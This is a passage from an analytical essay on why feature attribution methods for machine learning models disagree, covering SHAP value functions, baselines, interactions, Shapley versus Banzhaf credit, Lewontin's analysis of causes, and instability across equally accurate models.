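Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the right way to drop a feature. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers the program receives as input. Those numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and changing one of them leaves the others unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by inference but used independent replacement as an approximation because inference is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn others against "improving" SHAP by getting closer to the definition.

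Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, criticize a popular argument for SHAP, which rests on a theorem that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Researchers choose different ones and get very different results, so Sundararajan and Najmi say that uniqueness becomes meaningless. They also trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the features. When the value function used inference, the ignored features still received credit. If a lender had removed a sensitive feature from its model, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such attributions that the model was using it.

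Inference can also fail for lack of data. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact measurements, any one measurement singles out that patient. The first feature in an order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same amount, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be. Some of the conflict between the two versions may therefore be estimation error.

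The objection to independent replacement is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, 0) in the example. The functions f = x₁ and g = 6x₁ − 5x₂ return the same output on every input that can occur, because x₂ always equals x₁. Independent replacement gives attributions of (1, 0) for f and (6, −5) for g, while inference gives (0.5, 0.5) for both. The difference between f and g may not matter to someone who will only run the model on real data, but it should matter a great deal to an engineer who worries that one of the two columns might one day contain a mistake.

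Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that the right version depends on the application, and offer an experiment for each side. For the model side, they predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much more with rankings from independent replacement than with rankings from the other version. But in a linear model, independent replacement scores a feature by its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when the feature is set to the average. Independent replacement was therefore almost certain to do better, because the test repeats its calculation.

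Their experiment for the data side is fairer. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Inference recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did, because it shares credit with genes that the Lasso had dropped. However, Chen and colleagues got similarly good results from independent replacement when they trained a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while inference took six hours. A biologist who wants to learn about genes may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

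The two sides can interpret the same result in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from four features, without body mass index, and inference still gave body mass index credit. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a defect, while Chen and colleagues think it could help reveal that a model depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features. If x₂ in the earlier example is an applicant's race, a score of 0 correctly indicates that the program doesn't use race, and a score of 0.5 correctly indicates that its decisions correlate with race. A lender who cites the 0 as proof that race makes no difference to who gets a loan makes a wrong-target error, as does an auditor who cites the 0.5 as proof that the program uses race.

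This choice is one of the best cases for the different-questions reading. People can state both questions without mentioning Shapley values, different people need each answer, and the conflict disappears when the features are independent of one another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

The value function only partly determines which question a method answers, though. Sarpong and Commey say that independent replacement shows how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline. That describes leave-one-out exactly, but not the Shapley value, which also averages over cases where other features are absent.

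### Why interactions matter

A model is additive if each feature makes its own separate contribution:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions on such a model if they use the same fixed baseline x′. The change in feature i's own term is Δᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ′).

- Leave-one-out subtracts the output with feature i at its baseline from the full output. All the other terms cancel, which leaves Δᵢ.
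- The Shapley value averages the jumps that occur when feature i comes in. Each jump is Δᵢ, whichever features are already present, so the average is Δᵢ too.
- Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along the path. The slope for feature i depends only on xᵢ, so the sum is the total change in gᵢ, which is again Δᵢ.

If any two of these methods conflict despite a shared baseline and exact computation, the model must therefore contain an interaction. The plain gradient, however, can conflict with them even when the model is additive. For f = x₁² + x₂ at (2, 5), with a baseline of zero, the three methods give (4, 5) and the gradient gives (4, 1), because the gradient measures the rate of change at one point while the others measure the whole change from the baseline.

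Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) use this connection to reduce conflict in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. They write a model as a sum of single-feature terms and interaction terms, and compare how three methods treat the interactions. Partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages over the rest, ignores the interactions. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Permutation importance, which replaces one feature with random values and measures the effect, gives each feature the whole interaction. In the alarm function, each smoke detector has its own term worth 1, and their interaction is worth −1. The first treatment therefore gives each detector 1, the same score as adding it alone. The second gives 0.5, the same as the Shapley value, and the third gives 0, the same as leave-one-out.

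Even if a model has strong interactions overall, it may be almost additive within parts of the input space. Laberge and colleagues therefore grow a small decision tree that splits the data into regions where interactions are weak, then explain the model separately in each region, using only that region's data as the baseline. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The effect of the hour of the day peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Every tree they grew for this dataset split first on "working day".

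They tested the idea on 60 models (random forests and gradient-boosted trees) trained on six datasets. Scores tend to shrink in smaller regions, which makes them look closer together even if nothing else has changed. The researchers therefore compared their interaction-targeting trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees, which choose regions where the model's output varies little. The ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but the interaction-targeting trees reduced conflict more.

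This evidence supports the claim that interactions cause conflict among these three methods. It is less clear whether splitting the data resolves the conflict, because splitting also changes the question. Suppose the alarm data is split by whether the first smoke detector is on. Where it is on, the function is 1 + 0.3·x₃, so with the heat sensor's baseline at zero, every method gives (0, 0, 0.3). They agree only because the first detector is now on in the baseline too, and none of them divides the 1.0 that the smoke contributed. These attributions explain why this alarm scored higher than other alarms with the first detector on, but not why it scored higher than a quiet building.

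### Baselines and neighbourhoods

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) explain most of the conflict by differences in baselines. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity and have no baseline. Gradient×Input and LRP have a built-in baseline, usually zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the baseline. Methods in the fourth group approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines from the data.

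For example, let f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For a person with values (1, 1.5), a baseline of zero gives scores of (1, 1.5), and the average baseline gives (1, −0.5). The second feature drops from first place to last, and its score changes sign. Yet its scores under the two baselines differ by 2 for every person, so they are perfectly correlated across people. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants that Krishna and colleagues had used. The methods, except for the plain gradient ones, gave each feature highly correlated scores across defendants, even when they ranked the features differently for the same defendant.

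They then simulated data with 12 features with known effects, trained networks on it, and checked how well each method's scores tracked those effects. After they rescaled the features to average zero, most methods agreed closely and did well, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did badly. In another test, the methods had to identify which 10 of 20 features had any effect. When the effects were linear, the gradient did this almost perfectly. The ranking changed with the test, as we would expect if the methods answer different questions.

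Their conclusion about baselines goes further than these simulations support. The simulated data had no interactions and no correlated features. Without interactions, exact methods such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value cannot conflict if they share a baseline, and without correlations, the choice between independent replacement and inference makes no difference. The design therefore excluded the main other possible causes of conflict. It shows that baselines alone can cause conflict, but not how much of the conflict on real models is due to them.

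Han and colleagues compare methods in a different way. They prove that eight well-known methods each fit a linear formula to the model over some set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood. The formula matches the model's outputs in some methods and its slopes in others.

| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise |
| Gradient | The input plus noise that shrinks towards zero |
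| Integrated Gradients | The whole input, scaled by a random fraction between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient×Input | The whole input, scaled by a fraction close to 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | The input with some features switched off, weighted differently by each method |

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error of the best linear formula for the whole model. So it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because the proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that includes it, and users need not care about that neighbourhood.

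Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a network to predict countries' life expectancy, then altered the features each method ranked least important, which should barely affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

Even a linear model isn't a neutral test. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 3), the gradient returns the weights, (2, 1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns each weight times its feature's value, (0.2, 3). Han and colleagues count the weights as the right answer, so for continuous data they recommend the gradient and would change the Integrated Gradients formula. Koenen and Wright count the weight times the value as the right answer, so they call the gradient unsuitable. Both teams know exactly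 how a linear model works, and neither has found a mistake in the other's calculations. The disagreement doesn't show up in the alarm function without its product term, because every reading is 1 and the two answers are equal.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds a similar split between Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest groups of features that determine the output. It treats the two as equally valid standards of correctness, even for a trivial model, because Shapley values average over altered versions of the input, while minimal subsets concern only the input itself.

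### Matching before comparing

Sarpong and Commey's protocol checks these causes in order, starting with the output and features, then the value function and baseline, and finally the computing budget.

Matching the output can matter because methods that agree on one output can disagree on another. A classifier often computes a raw score and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the raw score is −2 at the baseline and each of two features adds 4, so the score with both is 6. On the raw score, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and adding each feature alone all give 4 per feature. On the probability, leave-one-out gives 0.12, the Shapley value 0.44 and adding each feature alone 0.76. The conversion creates an interaction between the features, because a second feature can add little once the probability is close to 1. Methods can therefore conflict even on logistic regression,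 one of the simplest models in use.

Most of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted would not get through the protocol. The conflict between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, for instance, fails at the second step because SmoothGrad has no baseline. The conflict between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on film reviews gets further if their settings match.

Under this protocol, whether a remaining disagreement counts as substantive depends on which choices researchers match. If they also matched the path, the perturbation distribution and the rule for summarising the results, they would be comparing a method with itself, and only computing error could remain. Stopping after the value function and baseline is reasonable, because those choices fix which facts about the model are relevant. Two rules may still divide the same total differently, and the five choices don't determine which rule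 is right.

### Philosophers on explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation, each with its own standard of success. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanism, explications make an output understandable to a person, expectation explanations give generalisations about how the model behaves, and role explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Yao also argues that an explanation should pick out the causes that make a difference to a particular contrast, and in feature attribution the baseline supplies that contrast. But the four types are too broad to settle most conflicts between methods. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both describe how one output depends on its inputs, so someone could accept all four types and still think one of these methods is mistaken.

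Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) compares explanation methods to idealised models in science. Physicists learn from imaginary frictionless planes because leaving out friction makes other patterns easier to see. Similarly, LIME's linear formula can be false of the model as a whole and still help people understand part of what it does. On this view, two conflicting explanations can both be useful as long as users know what each leaves out, but practitioners who picked a list because it matched their intuition did not know this.

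David Watson is more critical. In *Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), he complains that most methods leave it unclear whether they are meant to be faithful to the model or to the part of the world it represents. With the duplicated feature, for example, neither (1, 0) nor (0.5, 0.5) is right or wrong until somebody says which target is meant. Watson's complaint therefore counts against a careless form of the different-questions reading, which assumes that every method already comes with a clear question.

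### Could this excuse every method?

One objection is that any procedure answers some question. For example, a program that ranks features in alphabetical order correctly answers which name comes first. If a method's defenders can choose the question after seeing the result, no method can be wrong, and saying that two methods answer different questions doesn't explain why they conflict.

The reply is to require that someone state the question before seeing the answer, and that a user actually have that question. SHAP's history shows why the timing matters. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, the correct attribution for the duplicated feature is (0.5, 0.5), so software that returned (1, 0) had an estimation error. Janzing and colleagues then argued for a different definition, which made (1, 0) correct. They gave good reasons, and anyone may adopt their question from then on. But an analyst who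 had relied on the original definition and received (1, 0) still got a wrong answer to her question.

Requiring that a user have the question rules out the alphabetical program. It also rules out more realistic cases, such as using the dark-filler flood maps to find out what the model relies on, because those maps measure the effect of adding water.

Even when a method answers a question users have, the answer can tell them little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that for complex models, a single explanation gives no tangible information about the decision function unless the developer also guarantees that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable at nearby inputs. The claim holds for the gradient, which by itself gives no information about the model's output even a short distance away. The claim seems too strong for leave-one-out, because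 the score and the model's output at the original input together give its exact output at one other input.

Leave-one-out easily meets both requirements, as do two ways of treating absent features, independent replacement and inference. The Shapley value's averaging over orders is a harder case. An engineer can't learn from a smoke detector's score of 0.5 what happens if that detector fails, or if it is the only one left working. She can use the score if she has something to divide, such as a maintenance budget, and has already decided that detectors doing the same job should get equal shares.

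## Arguments that no fact fixes how credit divides

The engineer has to bring her own rule about equal shares because the alarm's formula doesn't contain one. Geneticists met the same difficulty when they asked how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, reprinted from 1974) argued that this question has no answer for an individual person.

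### Shares of a joint effect

Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of a single event.

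Finding out which of two alternative causes is at work is a different task, and Lewontin does not object to it. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from ordinary genes and an unlucky environment, and that question can have an answer. The hospital's question about whether its X-ray model relies on the lung or on a watermark can also have an answer, if the output responds to only one of them. The problem arises when the output responds to both and the effect of each depends on the other.

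Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by using a statistical technique called analysis of variance. They asked how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences, instead of how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that they had changed the question almost without noticing, and that the answer to the new question depends on the population.

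SHAP makes a similar move when it explains how far one output lies from the average output. Suppose a plant grows only if it gets both water and fertilizer, so f = x₁·x₂, and we want to explain the growth of a plant that got both. Independent replacement draws the absent features from a field of other plants, where a share p get water and a share q get fertilizer. Water's Shapley value is then

φ₁ = ½[(q − pq) + (1 − p)] = ½(1 − p)(1 + q)

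If half the plants in the field get water, water scores 0.25 when no plants in the field get fertilizer and 0.5 when they all do, even though the plant we are explaining is the same in both cases. If growth were simply x₁ + x₂, water would score 1 − p, where p is the share of plants that get water, however much fertilizer the field got. Lewontin allows the same exception. When two causes are additive, a difference in one has the same effect at every level of the other, so the analysis does describe how the causes work.

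Lewontin was worried because people took a high heritability, meaning a large genetic share of the variation in a trait, as a sign that changing the environment wouldn't help. But a trait with a heritability of 1 can change completely in a new environment. He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Researchers can't fill in that table for complex human traits because they can't raise the same person in more than one environment.

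Attribution researchers have an advantage because anyone with access to a model can compute as much of its norm of reaction as time allows. This norm is the value function v, which lists the model's outputs for every combination of present and absent features.

Some joint effects can be divided among their causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (first published in 1988), Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and neither calculation needs the result of the other. If a gravitational force of 3 units and an electrical force of 1 unit act in the same direction, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration.

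The alarm's heat sensor resembles gravity because it adds 0.3 whatever the other sensors read. The smoke detectors have no such separate effects to add up. Even the heat sensor differs slightly from the physical case, because an additive model has definite shares only after someone chooses a baseline. A particle without charge exerts no electrical force, so electricity has a natural zero that a feature such as an applicant's age lacks.

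Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. Northcott also regards analysis of variance as the wrong tool for comparing the strength of causes, but proposes a better measure.

W. V. Quine's work on translation helps clarify what it means for such a question to have no answer. Quine thought that two manuals for translating a foreign language could fit everything its speakers would ever say or do, yet give incompatible translations of the same sentence, with no further fact to make either manual right. He thought physics was different, because one of two theories that fit every possible observation could still be true. Many philosophers reject Quine's claim about language, but the contrast is useful for the alarm. Anyone who knows the alarm's formula knows every output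 it could give, so no hidden fact about it could favour a score of 0.5 over 0 or 1.

### A conflict that survives matching

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value clearly answer different questions, since one concerns a single removal and the other an average. The different-questions reading is harder to defend when two methods average the same changes in v.

The Banzhaf value is such a partner for the Shapley value. It is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who used it in the 1960s to measure the power of voters. It is the average change in v when feature i joins a set of the other features, with every set weighted equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every order in which the features can join, so each very small or very large set gets more weight than a mid-sized one.

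Suppose a model has four features, each present or absent. Its output is 1 if at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is present, plus 0.3 if x₄ is present. All four are present, so the output is 1.3. With all four absent, it would be 0.

Feature x₁ adds 1 if it comes before both x₂ and x₃, and otherwise adds nothing. It comes first among the three in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The other three features form eight sets, two of which contain neither x₂ nor x₃, so the Banzhaf value of x₁ is 2/8, or 1/4.

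| Features already present | Jump when x₁ comes in | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| x₄ only | 1 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Any of the six sets with x₂ or x₃ | 0 | 2/3 in total | 3/4 in total |
| Score for x₁ | | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Feature x₄ always adds 0.3, so both methods give it 0.3. The Shapley value therefore ranks x₁, x₂ and x₃ above x₄, and the Banzhaf value ranks them below it. Both methods explain the same output using the same features, baseline and value function, and neither uses approximation. This conflict passes every check in Sarpong and Commey's protocol, so they would call it substantive.

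The gap grows with the number of redundant features. With ten, the Shapley value gives each feature 0.1, and the Banzhaf value gives each about 0.002.

It is still possible to state the two questions. Imagine that each of the other features is present with probability p, independently of the rest. Then x₁ adds 1 with probability (1 − p)², the chance that x₂ and x₃ are both missing. The Banzhaf value sets p to one half, which gives 1/4. The Shapley value averages over every p from 0 to 1:

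∫₀¹ (1 − p)² dp = 1/3

Leave-one-out sets p to 1, which gives x₁ a credit of 0, while adding each feature alone sets p to 0, which gives x₁ a credit of 1. Feature x₁ ranks above x₄ whenever p is below about 0.45. The four methods differ only in how likely they assume the other features are to be present, and the model contains no information about that.

### Whether the axioms settle it

Defenders of the Shapley value reply that a mathematical proof supports it. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) repeats the usual form of the claim, that explanations meet a set of desirable criteria if and only if they use Shapley values, and adds that this result has drawn the attention of regulators.

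The value function v is already fixed here, so Sundararajan and Najmi's objection that researchers still have to choose one doesn't apply. Given v, the Shapley value is the only rule that treats interchangeable features alike, gives zero to a feature that never changes v, adds a feature's scores when two models are added, and distributes the whole total. The Banzhaf value meets the first three requirements but not the fourth, since its scores for the four features add up to 1.05 instead of 1.3.

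But the Banzhaf value also has a uniqueness theorem, which replaces the requirement about the total with one about merging features. Suppose a programmer stores x₁ and x₂ as a single column that is either present or absent. The model now has two redundant features instead of three. The Banzhaf value gives the merged column 1/2, the same as it gave x₁ and x₂ combined. The Shapley value also gives the merged column 1/2, but it had given x₁ and x₂ a combined 2/3. So the Shapley credit for the same two features depends on whether they are stored as one column or two.

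A theorem of this kind establishes which rule follows from a list of requirements, but not which requirements belong to the idea of credit. The best argument for the Shapley value is that shares of a thing should add up to the thing. That is convincing for a cake or a budget, but people don't always think of responsibility this way. If two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same glass, few of us would say that each committed half a murder. Courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss.

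A defender of the different-questions reading can accept all this and say that the Shapley and Banzhaf values correctly answer questions about different values of p, so the user should choose the question that matches her situation. Sometimes neither method answers that question. Suppose the features are sensors and maintenance records show that each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Setting p to 0.9 gives x₁ an expected contribution of 0.01, so x₄ matters 30 times as much. This is a definite answer to a useful question, but the 90% came from the maintenance records, not the model.

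The two readings disagree about a user who just wants to know which feature mattered more, with no further purpose such as dividing a budget or planning for failures. Nothing then makes either method the correct way to answer her question, so the indeterminacy reading seems right in this case. Experimenters who plant an either-or rule in a model face the same choice between methods when they specify the correct answer in advance.

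A lender could report Shapley values to avoid naming x₄ as the main reason for a decision, or Banzhaf values to avoid naming x₁, without miscalculating anything. A regulator who wants to prevent this has to specify the rule or the question, because inspecting the model more closely won't show which attribution is right.

### Shares and causes

No fact fixes the shares of credit in this example, but the formula still determines what the features cause, because it gives a definite output for each of the 16 combinations of features. Removing x₁ leaves the output at 1.3, removing x₄ lowers it to 1.0, and removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ together lowers it to 0.3. Everyone who runs the model will get these numbers, whichever attribution method they prefer. Similarly, the foreman of Lewontin's wall can't say what fraction of it the mortar-mixer built, but he knows what will happen if the mortar-mixer is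 absent.

Some facts about shares are determinate too. A rule is admissible if it averages the jumps that a feature causes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Leave-one-out, adding each feature alone, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all admissible. Every admissible rule gives zero to a feature that never changes v, because all of that feature's jumps are zero. Every admissible rule also gives x₄ exactly 0.3. Their scores for x₁ differ, but all lie between 0 and 1, inclusive.

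Rankings can be determinate as well. If x₄ added 1.2 instead of 0.3, every admissible rule would rank it first, since none can give the other features more than 1 each. An analyst could therefore report the smallest and largest jump for each feature alongside an average. The narrower the range, the less the choice of rule matters for that feature.

This agreement depends on everyone using the same value function, v. When v used inference, the unused copy of a feature received half the credit because the copy's presence changed v.

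A neural network can have a determinate reason for its choices despite conflicts like this one, if "reason" means what the output depends on. For the four-feature model, we can give a complete and true account without dividing credit: at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ was present, which added 1, and x₄ was present, which added 0.3. The model lacks only a single *main* reason that holds under every way of weighing the features. An applicant whom such a model turned down could still find out exactly which changes would have reversed the decision.

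A complete account of a large network may be out of reach. A thousand features have more combinations than any computer could ever run, so the facts exist but our evidence underdetermines most of them. The conflict between the Shapley and Banzhaf values also does not support the view that a network has no reasons because it has no beliefs or understanding. The same conflict arises for a one-line formula, and for a committee in which any of three members can approve a proposal.

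### What a score can guarantee about the model's behaviour

The model's responses are definite, so we can ask whether attributions reveal them. Bilodeau and colleagues investigated this for one of the most common uses of attribution, inferring how the output will change if one feature increases or decreases.

Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average of several baselines. Linear here means that the method scores each feature of an additive model as though that feature's term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

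Two models with a single feature illustrate this, with an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is f = 0.5·x. Model B rises from 0 to 0.6 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −0.5, so its output at x = 1 is also 0.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.5 in both models. But if x increases slightly from 1, model A's output rises and model B's falls.

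A user who sees only the score has to treat the two models alike. If she answers "falling" with probability h when she sees 0.5, she is right about model B with probability h and right about model A with probability 1 − h. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin, fair or biased.

The theorem extends this to any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Let the specificity of her test be her lowest chance of being right across all the models with the first behaviour, and let its sensitivity be her lowest chance across all those with the second. If she relies only on attributions from a complete and linear method, then

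specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing achieves equality, so no such test can beat it in the worst case. The proof uses a construction like the one above. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline. Two models can therefore behave identically near the input and receive different scores.

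The theorem requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include models that show the behaviour in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Standard neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods reveal the behaviour of linear models correctly.

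Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for rich enough classes of models, nobody can guarantee that a complete and linear method will beat random guessing about such behaviour. This does not mean that the method will mislead people about every network. Completeness and linearity are also compatible. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both, and the theorem would apply to nothing if no method could. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is therefore wrong to report the theorem as a proof that the two properties are incompatible.

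The result is also harder to dismiss than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, because here the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user chose.

A worst-case result can depend on strange models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves, f = a·xⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they prove that the attribution differs in sign from the slope in a quarter to a half of cases, given a suitable baseline.

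They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This is unsurprising, because both tasks concern small changes near the input and these three methods depend only on the model's behavior there. But on the images every method was close to guessing, so choosing a local method for a local question isn't always enough.

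Other ways of getting the answer do come with guarantees. For a small enough neighbourhood, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can always tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, a user can simply run the model many times. If the output never changes faster than some known rate L, then a test that samples n points within a distance δ and looks for a change larger than ε never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

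1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases for a single feature. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

These guarantees show that there is a discoverable fact about how the model behaves near the input. Someone who infers the wrong behaviour from a SHAP score makes a wrong-target error. The score correctly measures the change from the baseline, but they have used it to predict the effect of a small change to the input.

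The theorem doesn't support the indeterminacy reading. In the example with models A and B, one feature is responsible for the entire change of 0.5, so there is nothing to divide. Credit is fully determinate, but knowing it doesn't answer her question. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value also give both models 0.5, so she needs a different kind of measurement rather than another rule for dividing credit.

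### Conflicts between equally accurate models

Caraker and colleagues published an impossibility theorem of their own in May 2026, about features that are correlated in the data. They ask for a single ranking of the features that meets three demands:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the attributions for a model do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
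- It is complete if it decides every pair without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total, although both ideas go by the name of completeness.

For the proof, suppose that training can produce one model in which j has the higher score and another in which k does. A ranking without ties must put one feature first, say j. Stability requires it to put j first for both models. But k has the higher score in the second model, so faithfulness requires k to come first there. A ranking without ties therefore cannot be both stable and faithful.

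The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption that training can produce both models, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. The feature and its copy from the previous section satisfy it under independent replacement. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are equally accurate because the two features always have the same value, but f = x₁ gets attributions of (1, 0) and f = x₂ gets (0, 1). More generally, if two features play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a trained model gives a second model with the same expected error but with the two features' scores swapped. Random choices during training determine which of the two models a lender or a hospital gets.

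Inference would give (0.5, 0.5) for both models, so their order couldn't flip. But Caraker and colleagues prove that switching to inference does not solve the problem in general.

To estimate how often correlated features change order between models in practice, researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that more than a tenth of the models put the pair in the less common order. In a breast cancer dataset, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. In data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, because one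 feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are often too few to reveal a pair with a true flip rate of 10%. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in some places and about 60% in others. But the true share of unstable datasets could also be lower than 68%. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of only 5% will cross the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a dataset counts as unstable if any one of its pairs does. A dataset with 30 such pairs, if they were independent, would count as unstable about 90% of the time.

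The flips come mostly from changes in the model, not from errors in the attributions. Caraker and colleagues checked this on the breast cancer data by running KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, with a new random sample of 50 background cases each time. Of 435 pairs of features, 47 (11%) were unstable, and only 18 were with 200 background cases. When they trained 20 different networks instead, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. Their tree models gave identical rankings every time once they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns during training.

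The theorem therefore concerns which model results from training, not how credit divides within one model. The proof assumes that each model has a definite list of scores. Without the stability requirement, the impossibility disappears, and each model can have its own faithful ranking. Caraker and colleagues accept this, writing that a ranking from a single model is "not wrong" but that other people who repeat the training may get a different one.

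Correlated features differ from x₁, x₂ and x₃ above, though both cases involve redundancy. Those three features are redundant within a single function, and their Shapley and Banzhaf values differ even if nobody trains another model. Correlated features are redundant in the data, and a model may use only one of them. Independent replacement then gives that feature all the credit, so there is no dispute about how to divide it.

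Related studies also hold the method fixed and vary the model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the SHAP rankings of paired models that made the same predictions correlated below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons across 24 datasets. As with the auditor's two candidate models, the scores differ because the models compute different functions.

The vocabulary in this literature is easy to misread. Brunet and colleagues use the term "model indeterminacy" for cases where many models perform about equally well, so the data and the project's goals don't determine which one is used. In one demonstration, they trained 200 small neural networks that differed only in their random seeds and kept the best 3%, with accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

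They also analyse a type of linear regression in which a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value. The sign of the Shapley value can then flip between two good models only if the sign of the weight flips. Correlation between features makes this more likely because it widens the range of weights that fit the data about equally well. But anyone can look up the weight in any one of these models, so credit within the model is not indeterminate in the sense relevant to the indeterminacy reading.

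Conflicts between models can still do harm. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 equally suitable models and 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2% of the applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two features can't be told apart. On synthetic data, this brought the flip rate below 1%. On the breast cancer pair, the rate was still about 30% with averages over 25 models. It reached zero with averages over 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so the averages may have been identical.

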